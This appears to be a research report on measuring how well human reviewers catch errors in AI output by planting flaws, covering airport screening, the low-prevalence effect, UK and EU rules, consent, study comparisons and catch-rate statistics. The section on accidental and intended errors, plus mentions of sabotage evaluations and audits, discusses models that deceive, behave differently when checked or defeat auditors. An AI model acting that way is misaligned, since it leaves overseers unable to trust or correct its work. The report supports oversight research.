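Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep both the software tests and the covert tests. The software tests only how well screeners read X-ray images, while covert tests can also include bag searches and pat-downs. Screeners who meet threats only through the software may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. Office reviewers could make a similar mistake if they came to assume that every obvious error was planted.

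The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regularly tries to get guns and simulated bombs past its own screeners, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The public version leaves out the results. In an internal test in 2015, screeners failed to stop 95% of dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. International Airport Review cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate in a later investigation at about 80%.

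These figures are far worse than those from the European airport, but the two sets of tests are hard to compare. The later American investigation found weaknesses in equipment and procedures as well as in the screeners' performance, and the public accounts don't show how hard the tests were.

A test also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. GAO found that TSA officials sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should begin fixing a weakness. A more recent undercover audit led to a dispute over whether anyone had fixed the problems. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told lawmakers that the department had carried out every recommendation, and that its inspector general contradicted her.

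### Why people miss rare targets

Real threats are extremely rare in airport screening, which makes them easier to miss. Most experiments with planted errors remove this difficulty. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, baggage and medical images.

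The best evidence from live work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the 14 radiologists had missed in ordinary work, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight.

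| Study | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | 7% (in half of the pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, without corrections | 10% (in half) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | 4% (in half) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% (in half) | 30% (in about 1%) |

An early objection was that people often see the rare target but press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. As tools became rare, misses rose steeply in the group that couldn't make corrections, while the rise in the other group was small and not statistically significant. With ten people per group, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect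 when corrections were allowed.

An undo button could therefore help people who approve items every few seconds, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so hasty button presses probably don't explain most of their misses. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between a clinic and a laboratory could partly explain the radiologists' results. A perfect comparison is impossible, because the staff would notice if half of a clinic's ordinary cases had cancer.

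*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average. The shift in people's answers was larger in studies that gave them feedback after every item, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

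A type of target can also be rare even if targets in general are not. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### How frequent tests change the reviewer

An exercise full of planted errors can therefore considerably overstate how well reviewers perform. If Evans and colleagues had run only the laboratory test, they would have reported a catch rate of 88%, compared with 70% for the same cancers in the clinic. Testers can adjust an estimate for prevalence only if they know how strongly prevalence affects their own reviewers.

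Frequent tests might also keep reviewers alert, and airports partly rely on this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where students searched for a rare letter T among similar shapes. In one condition, the researchers scattered extra pictures with a T through the task and pointed out the letter after each answer. The students then found more of the other Ts, for which they got no feedback, and false alarms stayed very rare.

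The benefit did not extend to targets the researchers never planted. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted picture contained a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that planting drew the students' attention towards shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter. It did not make them examine more of the picture. If the same holds for checking AI output, a programme that plants only wrong figures could make reviewers better at noticing wrong figures without helping them notice a missing warning. Searching for letters is a much simpler task, though, so this needs testing with real documents.

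Other studies give mixed evidence on the benefits. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained airport screeners were better at finding threats in a set of bags that contained many, and that the improvement carried over to the next set, where threats were rare again. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms in an earlier experiment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

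Whether alertness distorts the result depends on how long the testing lasts. If a company plants errors for only two weeks, it measures its reviewers at a time when they may be more alert than usual. If an airport plants test items permanently, the tests become part of the ordinary job, and any extra alertness also helps screeners catch real threats, at least those that resemble the planted ones.

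Suppose one document in 300 contains a natural error, and testers continually plant errors in another 3%. About nine in ten of the errors that reviewers encounter will then be planted. To measure performance without the higher error rate influencing it, testers would have to plant errors much more slowly, as the American hospital did. The hospital took nine months to insert 50 cancers, and its estimate of the miss rate was still uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

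### What regulators ask of human review

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes a toolkit for auditing how organisations use AI. Its *Human review* page suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The exercises are meant to ensure that "human reviewer input is meaningful". They are optional, and are listed under "Options to consider" rather than "Ways to meet our expectations".

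The ICO's wording is ambiguous. Taken literally, it describes a test in which the reviewer disagrees with the AI and then receives misleading information, perhaps to see whether they abandon a sound objection. The ICO may instead have meant that testers should plant a wrong result and see whether the reviewer disagrees with it. A reviewer could pass either test and fail the other, because noticing an error takes different abilities from standing by an objection under pressure. The literal reading fits the context somewhat better, since the suggestion appears in a part of the toolkit about reviewers who introduce errors into the system.

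Under the toolkit, organisations should also document target accuracy rates and keep a log of the decisions that reviewers override. Both are useful, but the targets apply to the AI system's output rather than to the share of errors that reviewers catch. The log shows how often reviewers objected and why, but not how many errors they accepted.

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions require additional safeguards when they significantly affect people. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a manager who sees a red, amber or green score for each applicant. The manager reads the green applications closely but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those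 rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

A planted test could expose this habit. The employer could add a strong fictional application, mark it red, and see whether the manager notices the mistake. Reading the training materials would not reveal the habit, because the manager in the ICO's example had been trained to review every score.

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. According to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, reviewers must have genuine power over the decision, know what the system based its output on, and be free to reject that output. The summary mentions regular monitoring of recruitment systems for fairness and accuracy, but no minimum catch rate for reviewers and no duty to measure how many errors they catch.

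Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 does not set a catch rate or require anyone to test whether overseers notice errors.

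EU law is therefore stricter about screening baggage than about checking an AI's loan recommendations. A screener whose measured catch rate is too low must retrain, while a loan reviewer has no equivalent score to meet. There are practical reasons for the difference, since airports share a fairly standard task and a threat is easy to define. But an organisation can comply on paper with a rule that reviewers must have authority and understanding, and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

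### Consent, stress and safe removal

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether they would accept them. The maintainers had not agreed to take part. In April 2021, a leading maintainer rejected further contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They said they had made sure that none of the flaws would enter the software. Even if they had, that would not make up for using the maintainers' time and trust without permission.

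Reviewers can consent to planted tests without spoiling them. The 14 radiologists in the American hospital gave written consent before the study began, but didn't know which cases the researchers had inserted or when they would appear. None reported recognising an inserted case during ordinary work. Airport screeners also know that the software monitors them. An organisation can tell its reviewers that it will sometimes plant errors and how it will use the results, without announcing each error.

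Employees may find it hard to refuse, so how the results are used matters as much as consent. Neither Buser and colleagues nor Evans and colleagues measured stress, but a secret test that affects someone's pay could plausibly cause it. Reviewers might also protect themselves by objecting to more work that is sound, and testers who record only the planted errors that reviewers catch would mistake this for an improvement. Organisations without enough planted errors to score individuals reliably would do better to report results for the team and use individual mistakes for training. At the European airport, staff discussed the outcome of each covert test with the screeners involved.

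Testers must also remove whatever they planted. This is easy with threat image projection, because a screener who misses a fictional gun has let nothing dangerous through. The hospital had to take more care, so the researchers gave the inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked any official interpretation of them. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was part of the study before anyone could call in the fictitious patient.

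A planted error in code or a medical record is more dangerous, because the work can go straight into use once the reviewer approves it. Testers therefore need an automatic block on release that works even when the reviewer misses the error. They could give each altered item a hidden identifier that triggers the block, and keep the correct version ready to replace it. They should test the block before planting the first error, and check afterwards that no copy of an altered item remains in an email, a database or another model's training data.

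## What the studies share and where they differ

The main tests with planted errors differ in who did the checking, how many errors the checkers faced and what the testers counted. In the table, "unaided" means without the model's advice or criticism, and an empty cell means the study does not report the information. The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues used errors a model had made on its own, but the researchers fixed the error rate.

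| Study | Reviewers | Planted flaw | Share of items with it | Did reviewers expect errors? | Help | Catch rate or nearest measure | False alarms reported? | Unaided group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid contractors | Misleading summaries | 1 in 3 | Yes, had to list flaws | Up to 8 criticisms from a model | 27% of flaws alone, 45% with help | Only for flawed summaries | Yes |
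| McAleese and colleagues | Paid contractors | Bugs in code | All | Yes, had to list flaws | None for planted bugs | Lower than the model's own | Only for natural bugs | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 44 physicians | Wrong diagnostic advice | 3 of 6 | | Usual reference sources | 76.1% of first diagnoses right, 90.5% with sound advice | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | 72 physicians | Wrong diagnostic advice | 3 of 6 | Half got a reminder | Rating and coloured light for half | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher with reminder and light | No | No |
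| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Wrong mark | All | | Checklist of right and wrong parts | Harsh marks: 1.58 points from the fair mark with AI label, 1.38 with colleague label | No | No |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Wrong figures | 4 of 7 | Yes, saw an example | Rules on screen | 31% to 82% of errors, by type | Yes | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 192 online participants | Wrong answers | 1 in 4 | Yes | Chat, plus arguments for both options for half | 37.5% of wrong answers corrected | Yes | Own first guesses |
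| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 106 freelancers | Wrong answers | 1 in 4 | Yes | Web search, plus points to check for half | 73% to 74% of all answers right | Yes | Ten people |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong category | 12 of 40 | | None | 20% to 46% right when the suggestion was wrong, by experience | Yes | No |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher | Sabotaging models | 3 of 5 | Yes | Auditing agent | 3 of 3 models | Yes, 0 of 2 | No |
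| Buser and colleagues | 728 airport screeners | Images of weapons and bombs | 2.9% | Yes | None | Below 90% at first | No | All unaided |

Of these eleven tests, only the two by Recchia and colleagues measured both how often people rejected correct work and how well they did without the model.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The catch-rate column mixes different quantities. Saunders and colleagues counted flaws found, the trials with physicians scored diagnoses, and Goulas and colleagues measured the distance from a fair mark. Neither the diagnosis scores nor the distance can be converted into a catch rate.

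Even the true catch rates differ in how much guessing could contribute to them. Each question in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues had two options, so someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would correct half of its wrong answers. The 37.5% in the chat experiment is below that rate, although tossing a coin would also make half of the model's right answers wrong. Guessing can't find a contradiction in a long story, so the 27% in the summary experiment represents more actual detection than the 37.5% does.

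The comparison groups also differ. The first physician trial compared wrong advice with right advice, the summary experiment compared having a critic model with not having one, and the second physician trial compared two groups that both received wrong advice. An average of the three effects would therefore not answer any question an organisation might have.

Even within one study, by McAleese and colleagues, the size of the model's advantage over human reviewers depended partly on where the bugs came from. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time when the bugs were natural. A person had already caught all the natural bugs, which favoured the human reviewers.

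### Findings that recur

In most of these tests, reviewers missed a large share of the errors, even when they knew that errors were likely. In the second experiment by Vicente and Matute, 81.6% of the participants who received no warning later reported noticing errors by the AI. Yet the unwarned group as a whole made errors on about 30% of the samples where the AI's advice was wrong.

Wrong advice can also make people do worse than they would have alone, as the studies with mammograms, reasoning puzzles and tissue samples found. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another study, with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy below their baseline.

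People do respond to the quality of the advice, though. In the chat experiment, participants' odds on the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold on average when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they still moved towards the wrong answers.

The type of error strongly affects the catch rate in the emissions task, in code review and at airports. The emissions task alone would be weak evidence, because its lowest catch rate, 31%, appears to rest on a single table from the airline JetBlue. The similar pattern in code review and at airports makes the finding more convincing.

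Model help also seems to add more minor findings than serious ones. In the summary experiment, reviewers with the critic found more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest increase in minor ones. The experiments with 29 developers and with teams that checked published research suggest the same pattern.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without those comments, a second contractor gave supposedly flawless answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. But the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and nobody knew the right verdicts, so the gap may exaggerate the benefit.

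Models overlooked omissions in the peer-review test, but in the summary experiment most of the model's criticisms were about omissions. This may be because the model in that experiment could compare the summary with the full text. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found people turn against an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, but in their own experiment three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect.

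Financial incentives have no consistent effect either. Telling people about a bonus made no significant difference in the chat experiment or in the emissions task. Payment combined with feedback helped in the puzzle experiments, but because the two were tested together, it is unclear which one mattered.

### Causes and plausible explanations

Random assignment is the best way to tell whether something affects the catch rate or is only correlated with it. Testers have randomised how much effort it takes to correct an error and the form of the model's help, and they have also tried to change people's trust. Expertise can't be assigned at random, and none of the studies in the table randomised access to sources.

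The effect of expertise differed between studies. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. Sánchez considers the radiologists' experiment well controlled but warns against applying its percentages to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. In the online research experiment, medical or legal experience did not significantly predict how well the freelancers did on questions about medicine and law. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clearer effect on those with a postgraduate degree.

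These results may be compatible, because a radiologist can judge a mammogram directly, while someone with a general legal background may not be able to resolve a narrow point of evidence law. If that explains the difference, an organisation should pay more attention to whether its reviewers could do the task themselves than to their seniority. No study in the table tested this explanation.

**Access to sources.** Having the evidence is not enough for reviewers to catch errors. The contractors who reviewed summaries had the whole text and still missed most of the planted flaws, and the emissions table was on the same screen as the wrong figure. The test with threat hunters suggests that access is probably still necessary to catch many errors. Reviewers may also defer more to the model when checking is difficult, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports.

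The effect of time spent with the evidence is harder to interpret. After adjusting for other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that online workers who took longer over the emissions task missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Without that adjustment, time had almost no correlation with accuracy. Slower workers may also be more careful, so giving everyone more time might not have the same effect.

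Only the emissions task randomly varied the effort needed to correct an error. Requiring people to type the right value changed how they checked, but the reason remains uncertain.

Several experiments randomised the form of help, with mixed results. A list of specific criticisms helped people find flaws in misleading summaries, without appreciably changing how long the work took. A reminder and a coloured light improved physicians' scores. A list of points to research did not help the freelancers. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists did worse with a ranked list of diagnoses than with step-by-step reasoning.

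One possible explanation is that people can check a specific objection, but have to find the objection themselves when given a list of questions. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks, reviewers and models. To test the explanation, researchers could show two groups the same error, and tell one group "the report says the runway is closed" and the other "check the state of the runway".

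**Prior trust.** People who view AI favourably tend to accept more of its errors, as happened in the emissions task and the puzzle experiments. In the second experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants who accepted more of the wrong advice also rated the AI as more helpful. But they rated it after using it, so following the advice may have shaped the rating.

Attempts to change trust have had less consistent effects. Early errors had little effect, and warnings reduced mistakes in one experiment but hardly at all in a larger one. The AI label clearly mattered for harsh marks but not for lenient ones or for chest X-rays. Either trust is not the main cause, or labels and short warnings do not change it much. Many people suspect that a language model's fluent, confident text makes reviewers more trusting. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

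### Accidental and intended errors

Nearly all the planted errors in these tests resemble accidents. People wrote the misleading summaries to be hard to see through, but even those were fixed texts. A deceptive model could behave differently depending on who is checking, so tests with fixed errors may greatly overstate how well reviewers would do against it.

An average catch rate depends on the mix of errors. If accidental errors fell evenly into the four types in the emissions task, reviewers would catch about 67% of them. If every error were of the hardest type, they would catch 31%. There is no reason to expect accidental errors to be concentrated where reviewers are weakest, but intended errors might be. The lowest catch rate for any important type of error is therefore a better guide than the average when a model might be deceptive.

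Some ways people catch errors may also stop working. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions, which helped some participants in the chat experiment, would fail against a competently deceptive model. They also cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who had models argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. As the models got stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

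Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a small trial in which people advised by a model instructed to mislead them made worse decisions in the most aggressive condition, but also grew more suspicious. Most tests with planted errors record only whether the reviewer corrected the item, so they would not capture that suspicion.

Suspicion matters because catching one deliberate error could expose the rest. A reviewer who has an independent 30% chance of catching each error has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten. If the reviewer recognises that error as deliberate, the organisation can stop using the model and recheck its earlier work. If it looks like an honest mistake, the reviewer will probably just correct it, and the other errors will remain. To test this, researchers would have to record whether reviewers found an error and ask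 what they think caused it.

The audits of whole models also suggest that concealment makes auditing harder. Auditors did worse against models designed to defeat them, but these audits involved very few models.

Reviewers may also have formed an opinion before they start checking. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended. The evaluator knows what the model claims, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. Tests with wrong figures or marks don't reproduce that situation.

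Poor results therefore generalise to deliberate errors better than good results do. If reviewers miss most accidental-looking errors of some kind, an organisation has little reason to expect them to catch the same errors when a model makes them on purpose, unless the model's behaviour also arouses suspicion. If reviewers catch 90% of those errors, they have shown that they can handle that kind, but a deceptive model might make other kinds.

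## How to design an exercise and compute its result

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft the list of medicines each patient takes home, and a pharmacist approves or corrects the list. The hospital wants to know how many harmful mistakes get past the pharmacist.

### The decision and the flaws

The testers should first identify the decision that the check protects, which here is whether a list goes home with the patient. A pharmacist who comments on a wrong dose but approves the list anyway has therefore not caught the error. The testers should also agree beforehand on the catch rate below which the hospital would change its procedure, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

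The decision also determines where in the process to plant the flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) discusses companies where AI monitors watch the work of AI agents and pass possible problems to people. It recommends measuring detection from end to end, including problems the monitors never pass on. If the monitors pass on 80% of the planted problems and people recognise 70% of those, the whole process catches 56%. Testing people only on the problems the monitors flagged would give a result of 70%. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the people who work behind the monitors.

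Next, the testers list the kinds of error that matter, such as a wrong dose or a missing drug, and decide how many of each to plant. Litvak drew errors evenly from every category and warns that the kinds AI systems miss most may be the most common or important ones in practice. Planting equal numbers helps testers compare categories but can distort the overall catch rate. If pharmacists catch 90% of wrong doses and 40% of missing drugs, a test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 65%. If four fifths of the hospital's natural errors are missing drugs and the rest are wrong doses, pharmacists would catch only 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of them.

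The flaws can come from people, models or past errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used all three sources in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of sound and flawed solutions to difficult problems, with experts' notes on the errors. The longer version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), shows how much work each source involved.

GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, tried to make the errors subtler so they would fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts, which suggests that the model's first attempt often wasn't good enough.

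For another set, GPT-4 inserted errors into worked solutions to mathematics and science problems and described the changes. The researchers started with 187 solutions, checked and revised the results by hand, and kept 95. Some originals contained mistakes or lacked detail, and in other cases GPT-4 had not inserted a reasonable error. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right answer by coincidence.

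The third set used natural errors, which GPT-4 had made by itself on medical exam questions. Two clinicians assessed each answer, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer.

A hospital can find past errors in its incident reports. These errors are realistic, but all of them were eventually noticed by somebody, and experienced pharmacists may remember them. Using errors from more than one source shows whether the catch rate depends on the source.

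### Checking the flaws and the sound items

At least two experts who didn't create the planted error should confirm that it is wrong, that it matters, and that a reviewer could find it with the information available at work. More than one is needed because experts can disagree. When two medical reviewers examined model-written arguments about surgery for *FindTheFlaws*, at least one of them objected to each of 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of those.

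Testers should check the planted errors before the exercise. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) replaced 34 of an AI's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones and asked 12 experts to check the scores. It left eight of the 34 out of the analysis, because expert opinion was unclear or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. Dropping an error after reviewers have seen it can bias the result, especially if the testers know who missed it. An error that takes outside knowledge to find belongs in the test if reviewers need such knowledge in their ordinary work.

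Clues in the test material can also reveal planted errors. In the small code-review experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) found that comments in the code stated the rule that the code broke. In another case, a leftover line hinted at the bug, and one AI reviewer's catches fell from five out of five to two out of five after Zietsman removed it. Another reviewer had opened the files that described the correct behaviour. A pharmacist might similarly spot a planted error from an odd font or a recent edit in the file history.

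When an error is planted in an item, the rest of the item should be consistent with it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, planted errors in a model's answers to questions about databases. After changing a query, they ran it and had the model rewrite its answer from the result. Otherwise the old text would have contradicted the new numbers, and a reviewer could have caught the contradiction without understanding the mistake.

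The sound items need checking too, because if one has a hidden flaw, a reviewer who catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found this problem while repeating a study in which models judged whether short programs were correct. For one collection of programs, the published testing code defined the tests but never ran them. All 533 programs labelled correct therefore passed, and so did 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the tests, 26 of the "correct" programs failed and none of the buggy ones passed. The 533 entries also contained only 91 different correct programs, so a single wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.

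Farrag removed the programs with doubtful labels and had six models review the rest. Many of the programs that were labeled correct but that the models rejected turned out to be faulty. Farrag eventually found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit. With corrected labels, the models' false alarm rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7% when they gave only a verdict, and from 16.0% to 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the bug.

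The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked mainly at programs that a reviewer had rejected. A faulty program that every reviewer accepted could still be in the "correct" group. To avoid this, the hospital should have an expert examine every apparent false alarm and a random sample of the lists that pharmacists accepted, without telling the expert which are which.

### Running the exercise

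The testers then mix the altered items with sound ones. For example, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on 30 scientific papers, using one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies with about four errors each. Across the three altered copies, every combination of four error types and three levels of severity appeared once, except that one paper had too few equations for all the mathematical errors. This design separates the effect of an error's type from that of its severity without filling any one copy with mistakes.

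A human reviewer should see only one version of each item, because someone who has read the clean copy can spot the change from memory. The testers can randomly assign the versions to pharmacists. The share of altered items should be close to the real share of flawed ones, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. At a share of 2%, planting 60 errors requires 3,000 items, so the exercise takes a long time. A hospital that can't wait can alter a larger share of items, but it should report that share.

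Reviewers should keep their usual deadlines, queue and reference sources. If the pharmacists get ten minutes per list during the exercise but two on an ordinary afternoon, the result won't measure how well they review in normal work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI in software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and watching the length of the queue.

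Reviewers should know that the programme exists and have agreed to it, but not how many errors to expect. One clinician who worked on *FindTheFlaws* chose the official answer to 45.6% of the first 149 medical questions. Before the remaining 170, the researchers revealed that the model got only 20% of such questions right, and the clinician's rate rose to 57.6%. The rate for nine other clinicians, who split the same questions among them, hardly changed. The warning may not explain the first clinician's rise, because the later questions may have been easier for that clinician, but testers can avoid the risk by not announcing the error rate.

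To measure what a critic model contributes, the testers decide at random which reviews include its comments. Randomising individual items is efficient because each pharmacist then works both with and without the critic. But if the critic changes people's habits, the effect may carry over to the items without it, so it is better to randomise whole teams or weeks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends testing reviewers without the machine at regular intervals, and having them record a judgment before they see its recommendation. This shows whether a reviewer missed the error from the start or gave up a correct answer.

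### What to score

Reviewers should get credit only if they identify the planted error. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on papers with inserted logical errors, warns about criticisms that concern the altered claim without saying what is wrong with it. For example, a pharmacist who writes "please check the dosage section" has not identified a tenfold overdose. For decisions such as approving or rejecting a list, the testers can report both how often reviewers rejected the altered items and how often they did so for the right reason. These rates can differ a good deal. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at telling flawed science solutions from sound ones, but worse at naming the error.

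The marking scheme should allow for reasonable differences in how people describe an error. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed version of each science solution, and its answer about the first error still differed from the experts' in about a fifth of cases. The markers shouldn't know whether a reviewer had the critic's help.

Testers need to treat false alarms with the same care and score the final decision separately. In the teaching-video experiment by Dong and colleagues, experts rated each video before they saw the AI's score. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones, but they revised their ratings about equally often, 21% of the time after a planted score and 17% after a sound one. An expert who disagreed with the AI could keep the earlier rating, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how many errors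 got through. Testers have to compare the final rating with the correct one.

Testers can use checking time to work out when a check is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model check drafts of company figures by looking up lines in the original financial statements. The model caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error wastes 10 hours, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves more time than it takes when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts are wrong. These catch rates come from testing a model, not people, on 25 flawed drafts per setting. Testers could do the same calculation for human reviewers after measuring how the reviewers' catch rate rises with time.

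### How certain a catch rate is

Suppose the pharmacists catch 57 of 60 planted errors, or 95%. The familiar formula for a margin of error gives 95% plus or minus 5.5 points, a range that goes above 100%. The exact method, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids this. It looks for the lowest and highest true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

- At the lower limit, the chance of catching 57 or more of 60 is 2.5%.
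- At the upper limit, the chance of catching 57 or fewer is 2.5%.

The limits on the catch rate are 86.1% and 99.0%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to about 14%. That range may be wide enough to include both good and poor safeguards.

If the pharmacists miss nothing, a simpler calculation is possible. With a true miss rate of *q*, the chance of catching all *n* errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

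*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The number 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 catches out of 60, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. To show that it is below 1%, the pharmacists would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row.

The shortcut fails for very small samples. For three catches out of three, it gives a maximum miss rate of 3/3, or 100%. The exact lower bound on the catch rate, *p*, satisfies *p*³ = 0.05, so *p* is about 0.37. Auditors who identify all three sabotaging models, as in Anthropic's January 2026 audit, have therefore shown only that their catch rate for such models is probably above 37%. This bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of being wrong on the lower side. A two-sided 95% interval would start at 29%.

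### Results from the same reviewer

These formulas assume that every trial is independent. But if ten pharmacists each review 20 altered lists, the 200 results are not independent, because a careful pharmacist will do well on most of the 20 and a hurried one badly. The within-reviewer correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two results from the same person are than two results from different people. With *m* items per reviewer, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is:

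effective number = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 200 trials give about as much information as 69 independent trials. If the pharmacists caught 80% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, compared with 5.5 points if all 200 trials were independent.

| Reviewers | Altered items each | Total trials | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
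|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 69 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 82 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 |

Adding reviewers helps much more than giving the same reviewers more items. With ten reviewers and this correlation, the effective number cannot exceed 100, however many items they check.

Results can also cluster by item. If all ten pharmacists see the same 20 errors, one very easy error adds ten catches. Dong and colleagues had 312 expert judgments on planted scores, but these covered only 26 scores in at most 12 videos. They therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole videos at random, with all the judgments on each, and measuring how much the result varied. Farrag likewise grouped programs from the same task. When both reviewers and errors repeat, the analysis should allow for both kinds of clustering.

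### Skill and readiness to object

Signal detection theory gives reviewers' skill and their readiness to object a number each. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is zero when reviewers flag flawed and sound items equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion is positive when reviewers are reluctant to object and negative when they object readily.

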